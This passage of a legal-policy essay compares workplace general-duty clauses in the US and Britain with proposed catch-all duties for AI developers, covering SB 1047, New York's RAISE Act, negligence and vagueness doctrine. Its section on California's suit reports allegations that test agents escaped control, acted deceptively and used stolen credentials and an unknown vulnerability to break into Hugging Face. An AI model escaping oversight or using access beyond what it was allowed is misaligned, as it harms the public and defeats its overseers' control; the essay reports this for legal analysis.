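Heat is an example of a hazard that can move from the clause to a standard. OSHA currently relies on the clause to protect workers from heat, according to ISHN's *New regulatory agenda updates OSHA standards action*, and prioritizes inspections in 55 high-risk industries. Seven states, including California and Minnesota, have issued their own heat rules. A revised federal proposal is due in December 2026 and a final standard in October 2027, though Ogletree Deakins says the dates in the government's agenda are closer to guesses than deadlines. Once the standard takes effect, employers should be able to look up what they must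 provide instead of having to judge what a prudent employer would do.

An employer that follows a specific safety standard may still have to do more under the general duty if it knows that the standard leaves its workers in serious danger. In a 1987 case that Bacharach cites, the D.C. Circuit held that OSHA cannot excuse employers from the general duty merely because they follow a specific standard. This stops an outdated rule from becoming a safe harbor, but it leaves employers less certain about what they must do.

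### The British duty

Britain adopted its general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, four years after the United States. It did so partly because a government committee under Lord Robens had concluded in 1972 that there was too much detailed safety law. The committee thought that having so many regulations encouraged people to see safety as the job of inspectors rather than of the businesses that create the risks.

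Section 2 of the Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends a similar duty to anyone else the business might put at risk, such as customers, contractors and neighbors. The American clause mainly protects an employer's own workers. For example, OSHA cited TCP over the danger to TCP's crew, although both people who died worked for other employers.

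Neither section mentions a recognized hazard. In a 1993 case, the prosecution said that the Science Museum in London had exposed people outside to a risk of legionnaires' disease by allowing dangerous bacteria to grow in its cooling system. The museum argued that nobody had proved the bacteria reached the public, but the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough.

#### Weighing risk against cost

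The phrase "reasonably practicable" comes from older law, and courts still use the explanation of it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An unsupported section of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Board argued that supporting every roadway in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that this was irrelevant because the question was whether the Board should have supported the roadway that fell, and some roadways were plainly safer than others.

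Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it on the other. The employer is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant by comparison. If the two sides are roughly equal, the employer must take the precaution.

Suppose a machine has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing its operator each year, and a guard would reduce that to 1 in 10,000. The machine will last 20 years. The guard would then prevent

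(0.0005 − 0.0001) × 20 = 0.008 deaths

on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £16,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the guard only if it cost less than that. The *Edwards* test requires it unless the cost is more than *k* × £16,000, where *k* is the point at which the disproportion becomes gross.

| Cost of the guard | Cost divided by benefit | Probable result under *Edwards* |
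|---|---|---|
| £12,000 | 0.75 | Required |
| £30,000 | About 1.9 | Probably required, though it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test |
| £100,000 | About 6 | Open to argument |
| £400,000 | 25 | Not required |

These figures are invented, and the law sets no value for *k*. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's main workplace safety regulator, expects the disproportion to be larger where the risk is greater. Most employers rely on established good practice and never do this arithmetic.

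Under the American test, by contrast, a precaution is feasible if it is technically possible and the employer can afford it, so Cedar Springs could not defend itself by showing that extra staff would take a third of its profit margin. A rich American company might have to buy a guard whose cost a British court would consider grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Secretary would still need to persuade the court that a reasonably prudent employer would have bought it.

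#### The employer's burden of proof

Under the British Act, the prosecution must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed people to a risk. Section 40 then requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The employer has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities.

*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned a farm worker who died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over, and nobody knew exactly why. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the convictions and held that the prosecution did not have to identify and prove particular failings by the employer. An American citation on the same facts might well have failed, because *National Realty* requires the Secretary of Labor to specify what the employer should have done.

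The British rule puts the burden of proof on the employer, which makes sense where the employer knows far more than the prosecutor about how it runs its business. The rule is also harsh, because a breach is a crime that can lead to an unlimited fine, and the company may have to prove its innocence without knowing how the accident happened. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal found the reversed burden compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers choose to run businesses that create risks and are in the best position to explain their precautions.

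The House of Lords said in *Chargot* that the Act covers only material risks that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones. In *R v HTM* (2006), two workers had died when a lighting tower touched an overhead power line, and the Court of Appeal allowed their employer to argue that it could not have foreseen what they did. Employers in Britain therefore have some protection against liability for reckless employees, as they do in the United States, but in Britain the employer has to make the case.

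### When does the duty begin?

Suppose a furniture factory starts using a new flame-retardant powder. The powder slowly scars the lungs, but nobody in the industry knows this yet.

In the United States, the general duty clause does not cover the lung disease at first, because neither the factory nor its industry has recognized it. In the third year, the factory's nurse notices the same cough in several workers and tells the managers. The factory now knows about the hazard and must take feasible precautions, such as better ventilation. A competitor that uses the same powder but has no nurse may have no such duty until news of the disease spreads through the industry.

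The American clause is therefore slow to cover new hazards, and it can reward employers who don't look for them. The industry test reduces this reward because employers can't plead ignorance of a hazard that others in their industry know about, but it doesn't help with a hazard that the whole industry has neglected.

In Britain, the factory has duties from the day the powder arrives. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to its workers and others, and to review it when there is reason to think it is no longer valid. If the supplier's data sheet showed that the particles were small enough to reach deep into the lungs, the factory would have to consider what they might do there, and could not defend itself by saying that no other furniture maker had done so.

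The difference is smaller for a danger that nobody could have discovered. If every available test had suggested that the powder was harmless, a British court would probably find either that a reasonable person would not have appreciated the risk or that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An American court might decide that breathing thick dust all day is so obviously dangerous that no evidence is needed to show the hazard was recognized. The two systems differ most over undiscovered dangers that a company could have found by looking.

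| | American clause | British duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Mainly the employer's own employees | Employees and anyone else the business puts at risk |
| When it applies | Once the employer or industry recognizes the hazard | As soon as there is a material risk |
| What the authorities must prove | All four elements, including a feasible precaution | That the employer exposed people to a risk |
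| How cost can excuse the employer | The precaution is not economically feasible | The cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk |
| What can follow | A civil penalty and an order to fix the hazard | A criminal conviction and an unlimited fine |

The British approach requires more judgment from the employer, who has to decide how seriously to take the risk from a powder with no record of harm, how much to spend on ventilation, and when to stop investigating. If the employer gets this wrong, a court will examine the decision after people have fallen ill, when the danger looks much more obvious than it did before. An American employer can more often wait for a citation, a standard or an industry warning before acting, which leaves workers exposed to the powder in the meantime.

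Both duties are open about the source of the harm but closed about its kind. They protect life and health, so the investors in the $2 billion fraud could not rely on either to recover their money. (The proposals to give AI developers a general duty have to settle this question again.)

### How guidance makes the duties predictable

Few employers have to work out for themselves what a general duty requires, because regulators and industries publish advice on most familiar hazards. In the United States this advice mainly serves as evidence. OSHA's guidance does not bind employers the way a standard does, but in *Cedar Springs* the Commission could use it, along with expert testimony, to support finding a violation. Trade practice can show both that an industry recognizes a hazard and that a precaution is feasible, as the 100-foot buffer zone did in TCP's case.

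An employer's own documents can count against it in the same way. Cedar Springs had a written program for preventing violence, and one of the measures in the citation was to carry it out. But TCP's experience suggests that employers are no safer without such policies. TCP had no relevant procedures and lost. Their absence weakened its case, because the Secretary has to prove existing precautions inadequate only if there are some.

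British law gives some guidance a more definite status. The Health and Safety Executive can approve a code of practice with the government's consent. Breaking the code is not itself an offense. But if the prosecution proves that an employer failed to follow a relevant part of it, the court must find the employer in breach of the duty unless the employer shows that it complied another way. An employer that follows the code can be fairly confident that it has done enough on the matters the code covers. An employer with a better method may use that instead, but should be prepared to defend it.

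Ordinary guidance from the Executive has no such legal force. In it, the Executive usually tells employers that they are free to take other action, but that following the guidance will normally be enough to comply with the law. This is often all a small business needs. For example, a café owner can follow the published advice on slippery floors and hot oil without knowing the *Edwards* case.

Codes and guidance take time to write and can only address hazards their writers know about. The furniture factory would find plenty of official advice on controlling dust, which would help even though none of it mentioned the new powder. It would have less guidance if the danger were unlike anything in an existing code. British law would still require it to assess the risk and, if it had five or more employees, to record the significant findings, so an inspector could later see what it had considered.

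## Attempts to place a general duty on AI developers

California and New York have come close to giving AI developers a general duty like the one employers have. Each legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed the bill, and New York's governor negotiated amendments that removed the duty. Meanwhile, state officials and private plaintiffs have been suing developers under much older laws.

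### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training began, a developer had to write a safety protocol good enough to meet its "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could still train and evaluate the model but could not release it.

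The definition of critical harm had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity"

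The last part is a true catch-all because it specifies a level of harm but not how the harm must occur. It might well have covered the water-plant accident described earlier, if 80 serious injuries count as mass casualties, a term the bill left undefined. It is less clear whether it would have covered the $2 billion fraud. The loss was four times the bill's financial threshold, but a court might doubt that investors' losses are a harm to "public safety and security". Judges also tend to interpret general words at the end of a list in light of the specific items that precede them.

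SB 1047 also required developers to assess each year the risk that their protocols, even if followed, would not prevent critical harm. A senior officer had to sign the assessment, which went to the Attorney General. Collman, Rogero and Brewer later criticized developers for not estimating this risk, though the bill did not require a numerical estimate.

The Attorney General could have sued for damages, a court order or a civil penalty. For a violation that hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing could have paid up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one.

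In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz defended the bill by arguing that reasonable care is already the default standard in common law and does not require a developer to prevent every harm. On this view, the bill's main change was to let the state enforce the duty before a catastrophe.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that it covered models because of their size and cost rather than their danger. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence, and pointed out that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks".

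The objection about size is a reason to cover more models rather than to drop the duty. It also can't have been decisive, since a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure. His preference for known risks is a more serious problem for any catch-all, because the clause on "other grave harms" was meant to cover dangers that nobody could yet demonstrate. Newsom did not mention that clause or the reasonable-care standard. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but waiting for evidence of an unprecedented hazard may mean waiting until it causes one.

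The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that Newsom also commissioned AI experts to write a report to guide state policy. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but it included no general duty of reasonable care and no clause for comparable harms.

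### New York's bar on unsafe releases

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The National Law Review puts the threshold for casualties at 100 people killed or seriously injured. The harm also had to arise from certain scenarios, which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as weapons of mass destruction and models that commit crimes without meaningful human intervention. A developer would therefore have had to judge how much risk was unreasonable, but only for the listed dangers, which would not have included the water-plant accident.

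The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses the deployment bar under the heading "Strict Liability". The label partly fits because the bar concerned the risk the model posed rather than the developer's effort. A developer that tested carefully but honestly missed a danger might still have broken the law. But the word "unreasonable" would have let a court weigh the risk against the model's benefits and the cost of reducing it, so the developer would not have been liable for every harm.

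Governor Kathy Hochul criticized the bill for imposing "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on a version that used much of the Californian text. Large developers must now publish a framework and follow it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

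| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk | No release at an unreasonable risk | None |
| Harms covered | Three named kinds, and others of comparable severity | Named scenarios | Named scenarios |
| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier safety framework |
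| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | Amended before taking effect | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives substantial help with biological weapons, but the developer's framework allows release with only light safeguards. Under the bill passed in June 2025, New York could have argued that the release itself was illegal. The amended act lets the state punish a developer for violating its framework but gives the state much less power over a weak framework, so this developer would have a good defense if it had published the framework, described the risks truthfully and done what the framework said.

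*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar point while the RAISE Act still contained the prohibition. It argued that requiring reasonable protocols and forbidding unreasonable risks would provide "recourse against companies that fail to protect the public".

The amendments did widen the range of harms the act covers. The earlier text covered a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions were a "substantial factor" in it. The Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended version drops both limits. Developers must therefore plan for risks that are more remote, although the act no longer forbids them to take unreasonable risks.

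Hochul had a point about specificity, since developers can learn very little from the phrase "unreasonable risk" by itself. But the amended act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, which it could have used to explain what counts as unreasonable, much as Britain's Health and Safety Executive does for employers.

### Negligence as an unwritten catch-all

A developer can owe a duty of care even where no AI statute applies. Under the law of negligence, which judges have mostly developed case by case, a person who carelessly injures someone else may have to pay for the harm. There is no list of hazards. If one of the people hurt in the water-plant accident sued the model's developer, she would generally have to establish five things:

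- **Duty.** The developer owed care to people in her position. A court would be more likely to agree if the developer had marketed the model to public utilities.
- **Breach.** A reasonable developer would have done more, such as testing how the model handles sensor readings.
- **Foreseeability.** Harm of this general kind was predictable, even if nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events.
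- **Causation.** She would have escaped injury if the developer had taken the precaution. The developer might answer that the city's engineer should have caught the mistake.
- **Damage.** She suffered actual harm. A near miss is not enough.

Two old cases about boats still shape how American courts think about breach. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is required if

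*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose tests costing $3 million would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point. They would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped them would be negligent. Juries seldom do this sum, and for an unlisted hazard nobody may have a figure for *P*.

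In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer therefore can't win a negligence case just by showing that no other company's framework covers the hazard.

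Negligence law works fairly well when a familiar harm comes about in a new way, because the plaintiff needs to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. It is much less useful against a hazard that nobody could have anticipated. It also fits the investment fraud badly, because courts are reluctant to make a careless company pay for purely financial losses to people it never dealt with, such as these investors. The developer would also argue that the customer's crime caused the loss, though that argument is weaker if fraud of this kind was foreseeable.

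Plaintiffs are now trying these ideas against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general filed a suit about ChatGPT with ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that seven families sued after a mass shooting at a Canadian school, alleging that the shooter had had troubling conversations with ChatGPT. Eight other states sued in October, and Bernard and Hendrix compare those suits to earlier claims against Meta (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

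In one private lawsuit, the plaintiff alleges that she reported a user who was stalking her, and that OpenAI called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If she can prove this, her report will be strong evidence that the company knew of the danger. It would play much the same role as a government notice to an exporter, except that it came from a member of the public.

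All these harms are far too small for a frontier safety framework, so negligence law can cover much that frameworks leave out. It is less certain that it will, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described several of the early claims as "untested theories".

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, without relying on negligence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two older and very broad laws:

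- The **Unfair Competition Law** prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards.
- **Public nuisance** covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

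These claims suit the case better than negligence would. A person suing for negligence must already have suffered damage, whereas a state can ask a court to end a public nuisance that threatens further harm. The laws also apply whether a company is developing a product or selling it, so they could cover a stage of development for which OpenAI's framework required few safeguards.

The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, yet it removed protections for testing and ran the models in an environment that they could exploit. The complaint also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out. The state argues that some attack of this kind was likely, without claiming that anyone could have predicted one on Hugging Face in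 particular. Courts usually approach foreseeability in negligence cases this way too.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in and said that its AI used stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability. Claims that are still only allegations include that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, deceived the public and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though that total depends on what counts as losing control.

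The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI developers had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

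That response may not help OpenAI much in court. If every major developer had identified the problem, then the industry recognized the hazard, which is one of the things OSHA has to prove against an employer. OpenAI could still argue that it was no less careful than its competitors, but under *The T.J. Hooper*, matching industry practice does not rule out negligence.

Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the main accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is at a very early stage, and the court does not appear to have ruled on anything yet. If the two sides settle, the court may never decide whether the attack was foreseeable.

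### Frameworks as evidence

A framework that names a hazard is good evidence that the developer recognized it. OpenAI has tracked cyberattacks since 2023, so it could hardly claim that the danger was unknown. Frameworks are weaker evidence of what a careful developer should do, since each company writes its own. Under SB 1047, courts would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. These factors were to be "relevant but not conclusive", which is roughly how American courts already treat a company's internal rules.

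If a framework doesn't list a hazard, a plaintiff would probably learn more from the company's internal records. If meeting minutes show that staff proposed adding fraud to the framework and executives refused, they prove that the company knew about the danger, but they may also contain a sensible reason for the decision. A company that never discussed fraud would have no such record to show that it knew about the danger or that it had been careful.

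On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they built much of their case from the defendants' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the plaintiffs write. Using developers' warnings against them in court could make them less candid, since a cautious lawyer might advise executives to say less.

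Californian and European law require developers to document certain risks, and companies that sell shares must tell investors about important ones. Staying silent is also a poor legal defense, as the TCP case showed. But no AI law in the United States requires a developer to write about hazards outside the statutory definition. Developers who fear lawsuits are therefore likely to cut back most on the records that a catch-all needs.

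Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting some of those records. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that owners are not afraid to make them. A similar rule could keep a developer's search for unlisted hazards out of damages suits while letting regulators read the results. The protection would need to end once staff had reported a serious danger to senior management. Otherwise, it would protect a company that knew about the danger and did nothing.

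### Safe harbors and juries

A statutory duty would probably bring pressure for a safe harbor for developers that meet certain conditions. Dean Ball proposed one version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government-licensed private bodies would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from certain lawsuits over misuse by their customers. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, appears to offer protection on easier terms. Under the bill, the developer would write its own safety protocol, including tests for "reasonably foreseeable" critical harms.

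In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues instead that courts should hold developers strictly liable for certain harms, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness. He also recommends punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, because no company can pay for the very worst outcomes. In a hypothetical case where a developer can pay at most $100 billion and a disaster costs $5 trillion, a lawsuit could make the developer bear only 2% of the loss.

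OpenAI proposed liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. In a markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that OpenAI states this as a single principle and never defines "severe risk". The blueprint would also override state AI laws, and the think tank warns that this could happen before the federal system was ready to replace them. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The government could then act before harm occurred, but officials would still need to know what to test for.

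Opponents of an open duty often object that juries would end up setting AI safety standards in hindsight. A verdict settles one case, usually without giving reasons, and a jury in another state may reach the opposite view of the same safeguard. A developer that releases one model across the country might have to plan for the strictest jury.

Juries already decide whether surgeons and engineers were careful enough, with help from expert witnesses, and judges can dismiss weak claims. The objection to judging developers in court afterward still has force for listed hazards, because a regulator could study those and publish a standard in advance. It is weaker for unlisted hazards, because nobody can write a standard for a danger that nobody has described. If a court doesn't judge the developer afterward in those cases, the developer may not be judged at all.

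A safe harbor could make that gap worse if it protected any developer that followed its own framework. The developer of the water-plant model could then avoid liability because its framework didn't mention water plants. British law avoids this problem with its approved codes of practice, which help an employer only on the matters they cover. An AI safe harbor could work the same way. It could protect a developer that met a published standard on biological weapons from claims about those weapons, while ordinary negligence law would still apply to other claims.

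## What open-ended clauses cost in predictability

A developer sued for negligence learns exactly how much care it owed only when the court rules, possibly years after releasing the model. Most open-ended clauses cause some uncertainty of this kind.

Open-ended clauses can make the law unpredictable in two ways. They can deny developers fair notice, so that a developer can't tell in advance what the law requires, and they can lead different officials to decide the same case differently. Either problem can occur without the other. In export control, an exporter who receives an "is informed" letter from BIS knows which sale needs a license, but BIS can warn one exporter about a customer without warning its competitors. Conversely, an official who has privately decided to treat every large fraud as a serious risk will be consistent, but developers will still have to guess what she thinks.

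An agency could measure consistency by giving two reviewers the same 100 cases, but it would have to allow for agreement by chance. If each reviewer picked ten cases at random as falling under the clause, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, mainly because both would leave out most cases.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the classic economic analysis of this choice, distinguishes laws by when they get their content. Legislators settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court supplies much of the content afterward. The distinction doesn't depend on how simple or detailed the law is.

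A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to study the problem in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would think, and each court has to work out the answer. Rules therefore suit situations that are frequent and similar, while standards suit those that are rare and varied. Let *W* be the extra cost of writing a rule, *n* the number of times anyone will have to apply the law, *s* the cost of applying a standard once, and *r* the cost of applying a rule once. The rule is cheaper overall if

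*W* < *n* × (*s* − *r*)

Suppose a detailed rule on testing models for biological weapons would cost $3 million more to write than a general standard, but each use would cost $20,000 instead of $80,000. The rule would save $60,000 per use, so it would recover the extra $3 million after 50 uses. If twelve developers each released five models a year, they would reach 50 uses in ten months.

Now suppose experts can imagine 1,000 other dangerous uses, each with a 1% chance of arising in a given year. Writing a rule for every one would cost $3 billion. Only about ten would arise each year, and judging those under a standard would cost $800,000. These figures are invented, but the standard would still be cheaper even if they changed a lot. Also, nobody can write a specific rule for a use that no one has imagined.

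Unforeseen uses of AI seem to call for a standard, but everyone who might be covered has to consider whether it applies, and most of them are doing nothing wrong. If a clause required developers to stop any use that might cause serious harm, they would have to apply that standard to every conversation. At ten cents a judgment, checking 10 million conversations a day would cost $1 million a day. A clause with a rarer trigger, such as a written warning from an employee, would require far fewer judgments.

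A new use may also become common quickly. Once one customer discovers it, thousands of others can try it on the same model, and the later cases will look much like the first. At that point, writing a rule probably takes less work than judging each case, and the use belongs on the list.

Kaplow also expects people to follow published rules more closely than standards that courts will fill in later, if the rules are easier to look up. A developer that can't easily find out what a catch-all requires may do too little to comply, or refuse a lot of harmless business to be safe.

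### Why two residual clauses failed

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a catch-all clause. It explained that a criminal law is unconstitutional if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if its standards are so loose that officials can enforce it however they like.

The law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for people caught with a gun who had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offenses. Its definition of a violent felony named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and added any crime that "otherwise" involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else. Prosecutors argued that this residual clause covered Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun.

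Under the Court's earlier decisions, judges could not consider what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun. They had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and decide whether it was dangerous enough. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion identified two uncertainties in this exercise:

- **How to measure the risk.** Judges had no reliable way to decide what the ordinary case looked like. In an earlier case on attempted burglary, the majority had imagined a violent encounter with a police officer or homeowner. Scalia, dissenting, had imagined someone shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away.
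- **How much risk was enough.** The named crimes gave little help, because burglary and extortion can be very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all.

The combination made the clause unconstitutional. Scalia accepted that each uncertainty might be tolerable on its own.

The clause had not become clearer as courts decided more cases, though legal standards usually do. The Supreme Court had already ruled on it four times without finding a test that worked generally. Lower courts disagreed even about what to consider. To decide whether conspiracy was a violent felony, some judges looked only at the danger of making the agreement, while others also considered the chance that the conspirators would carry it out.

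The government argued that some crimes were obviously risky enough to fall under the clause. Scalia replied that a few clear cases don't make a vague law constitutional. In 1921 the Court had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that Johnson should win but saw no need to strike down the clause. He would have held that possessing the shotgun was not a violent felony, and he pointed out that the Court had managed to apply the clause in four earlier cases.

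Three years later, in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar clause that, unlike the one in Johnson's case, did not follow a list of crimes. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions, for committing a "crime of violence", a term that included any felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of physical force. The Court ruled against the clause by five votes to four because judges again had to compare an imagined ordinary case with an unclear level of risk. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion rejected the idea that the list had made the earlier clause vague.

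Neither decision rules out open-ended laws. The Court said it did not doubt that a law can constitutionally apply words such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did, and many criminal laws do this.

New York's original bar on releasing an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk would probably have been on the safer side of this line. A court would have considered a particular model, its test results and its safeguards, though it would also have had to imagine how people would use the model. A law that applied to any model "of a type that ordinarily poses serious risks" would be more vulnerable, because judges would have to invent a typical model as well as decide how much risk was too much. Courts have avoided a similar problem with OSHA's general duty clause by tying each case to a specific hazard and a feasible precaution.

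The Supreme Court has generally tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties, which is what most AI laws impose. In *Dimaya*, however, four justices applied the strict criminal-law test to deportation because of its severity. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, doubted that civil laws should usually get more leeway, since many impose sanctions as severe as criminal penalties. A large developer can easily absorb a $1 million fine. But if the state could force the developer to withdraw its main product, the developer might persuade a court to demand clearer wording.

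### When a list narrows the words that follow it

A court that thinks a catch-all is too broad can also interpret it narrowly instead of striking it down. One way is *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". Under this principle, when general words follow a list of specific things, courts usually read the general words to cover only similar things.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle in *Yates v. United States* (2015). In 2007 an officer inspecting John Yates's fishing boat found 72 undersized red grouper and told him to keep them in crates until he reached port. Yates had a crew member throw them overboard and replace them with other fish. Prosecutors charged him under a law that Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal. It set a maximum sentence of 20 years for destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation.

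The Court ruled for Yates by five votes to four, even though a fish is a tangible object. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four justices, reasoned that Congress would not have mentioned records and documents if it had meant every physical object. She concluded that "tangible object" covered only objects that people use to record or preserve information, such as hard drives. The law's title, its verbs and its place in the statute supported the same reading. For example, a person cannot make "a false entry in" a fish. Justice Samuel Alito, who cast the deciding vote, wrote that Congress uses catch-alls for "known unknowns", but that the things they cover should resemble the items on the list.

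Justice Kagan dissented, calling the phrase "broad, but clear". Anyone can tell whether something is a physical object, but after *Yates* a lawyer may have to argue about whether it is enough like a document. The narrow reading spared Yates a felony conviction he could hardly have expected, but it probably made borderline cases harder to predict.

In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach to another clause in the same act. The clause punishes anyone who tampers with records or objects needed for an official proceeding, or who "otherwise obstructs" one. Prosecutors had used it against a man accused of joining the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Chief Justice John Roberts compared the clause to a zoo sign that tells visitors not to pet, feed, yell or throw objects at the animals, "or otherwise disturb them". He reasoned that a visitor who eats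 lunch in front of a hungry gorilla hasn't broken the rule, even if he disturbs the animal.

The Court voted six to three to limit the clause to conduct that impairs evidence or other things used in the proceeding. The clause could still cover unlisted ways of causing the listed type of harm, such as creating false evidence, but not other types of harm, even though its wording seemed to include them.

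Suppose an AI law applied to "biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other severe risks". A court might well extend the law to a new kind of weapon. The $2 billion investment fraud would be much harder to include, because the developer could argue that the named risks are all sudden threats to people's lives or to essential systems. The water-plant accident would be a closer case, because it injures people, as a weapon would, but nobody meant any harm and the model never escaped control. Two sensible judges could disagree about whether the accident is similar enough to the named risks.

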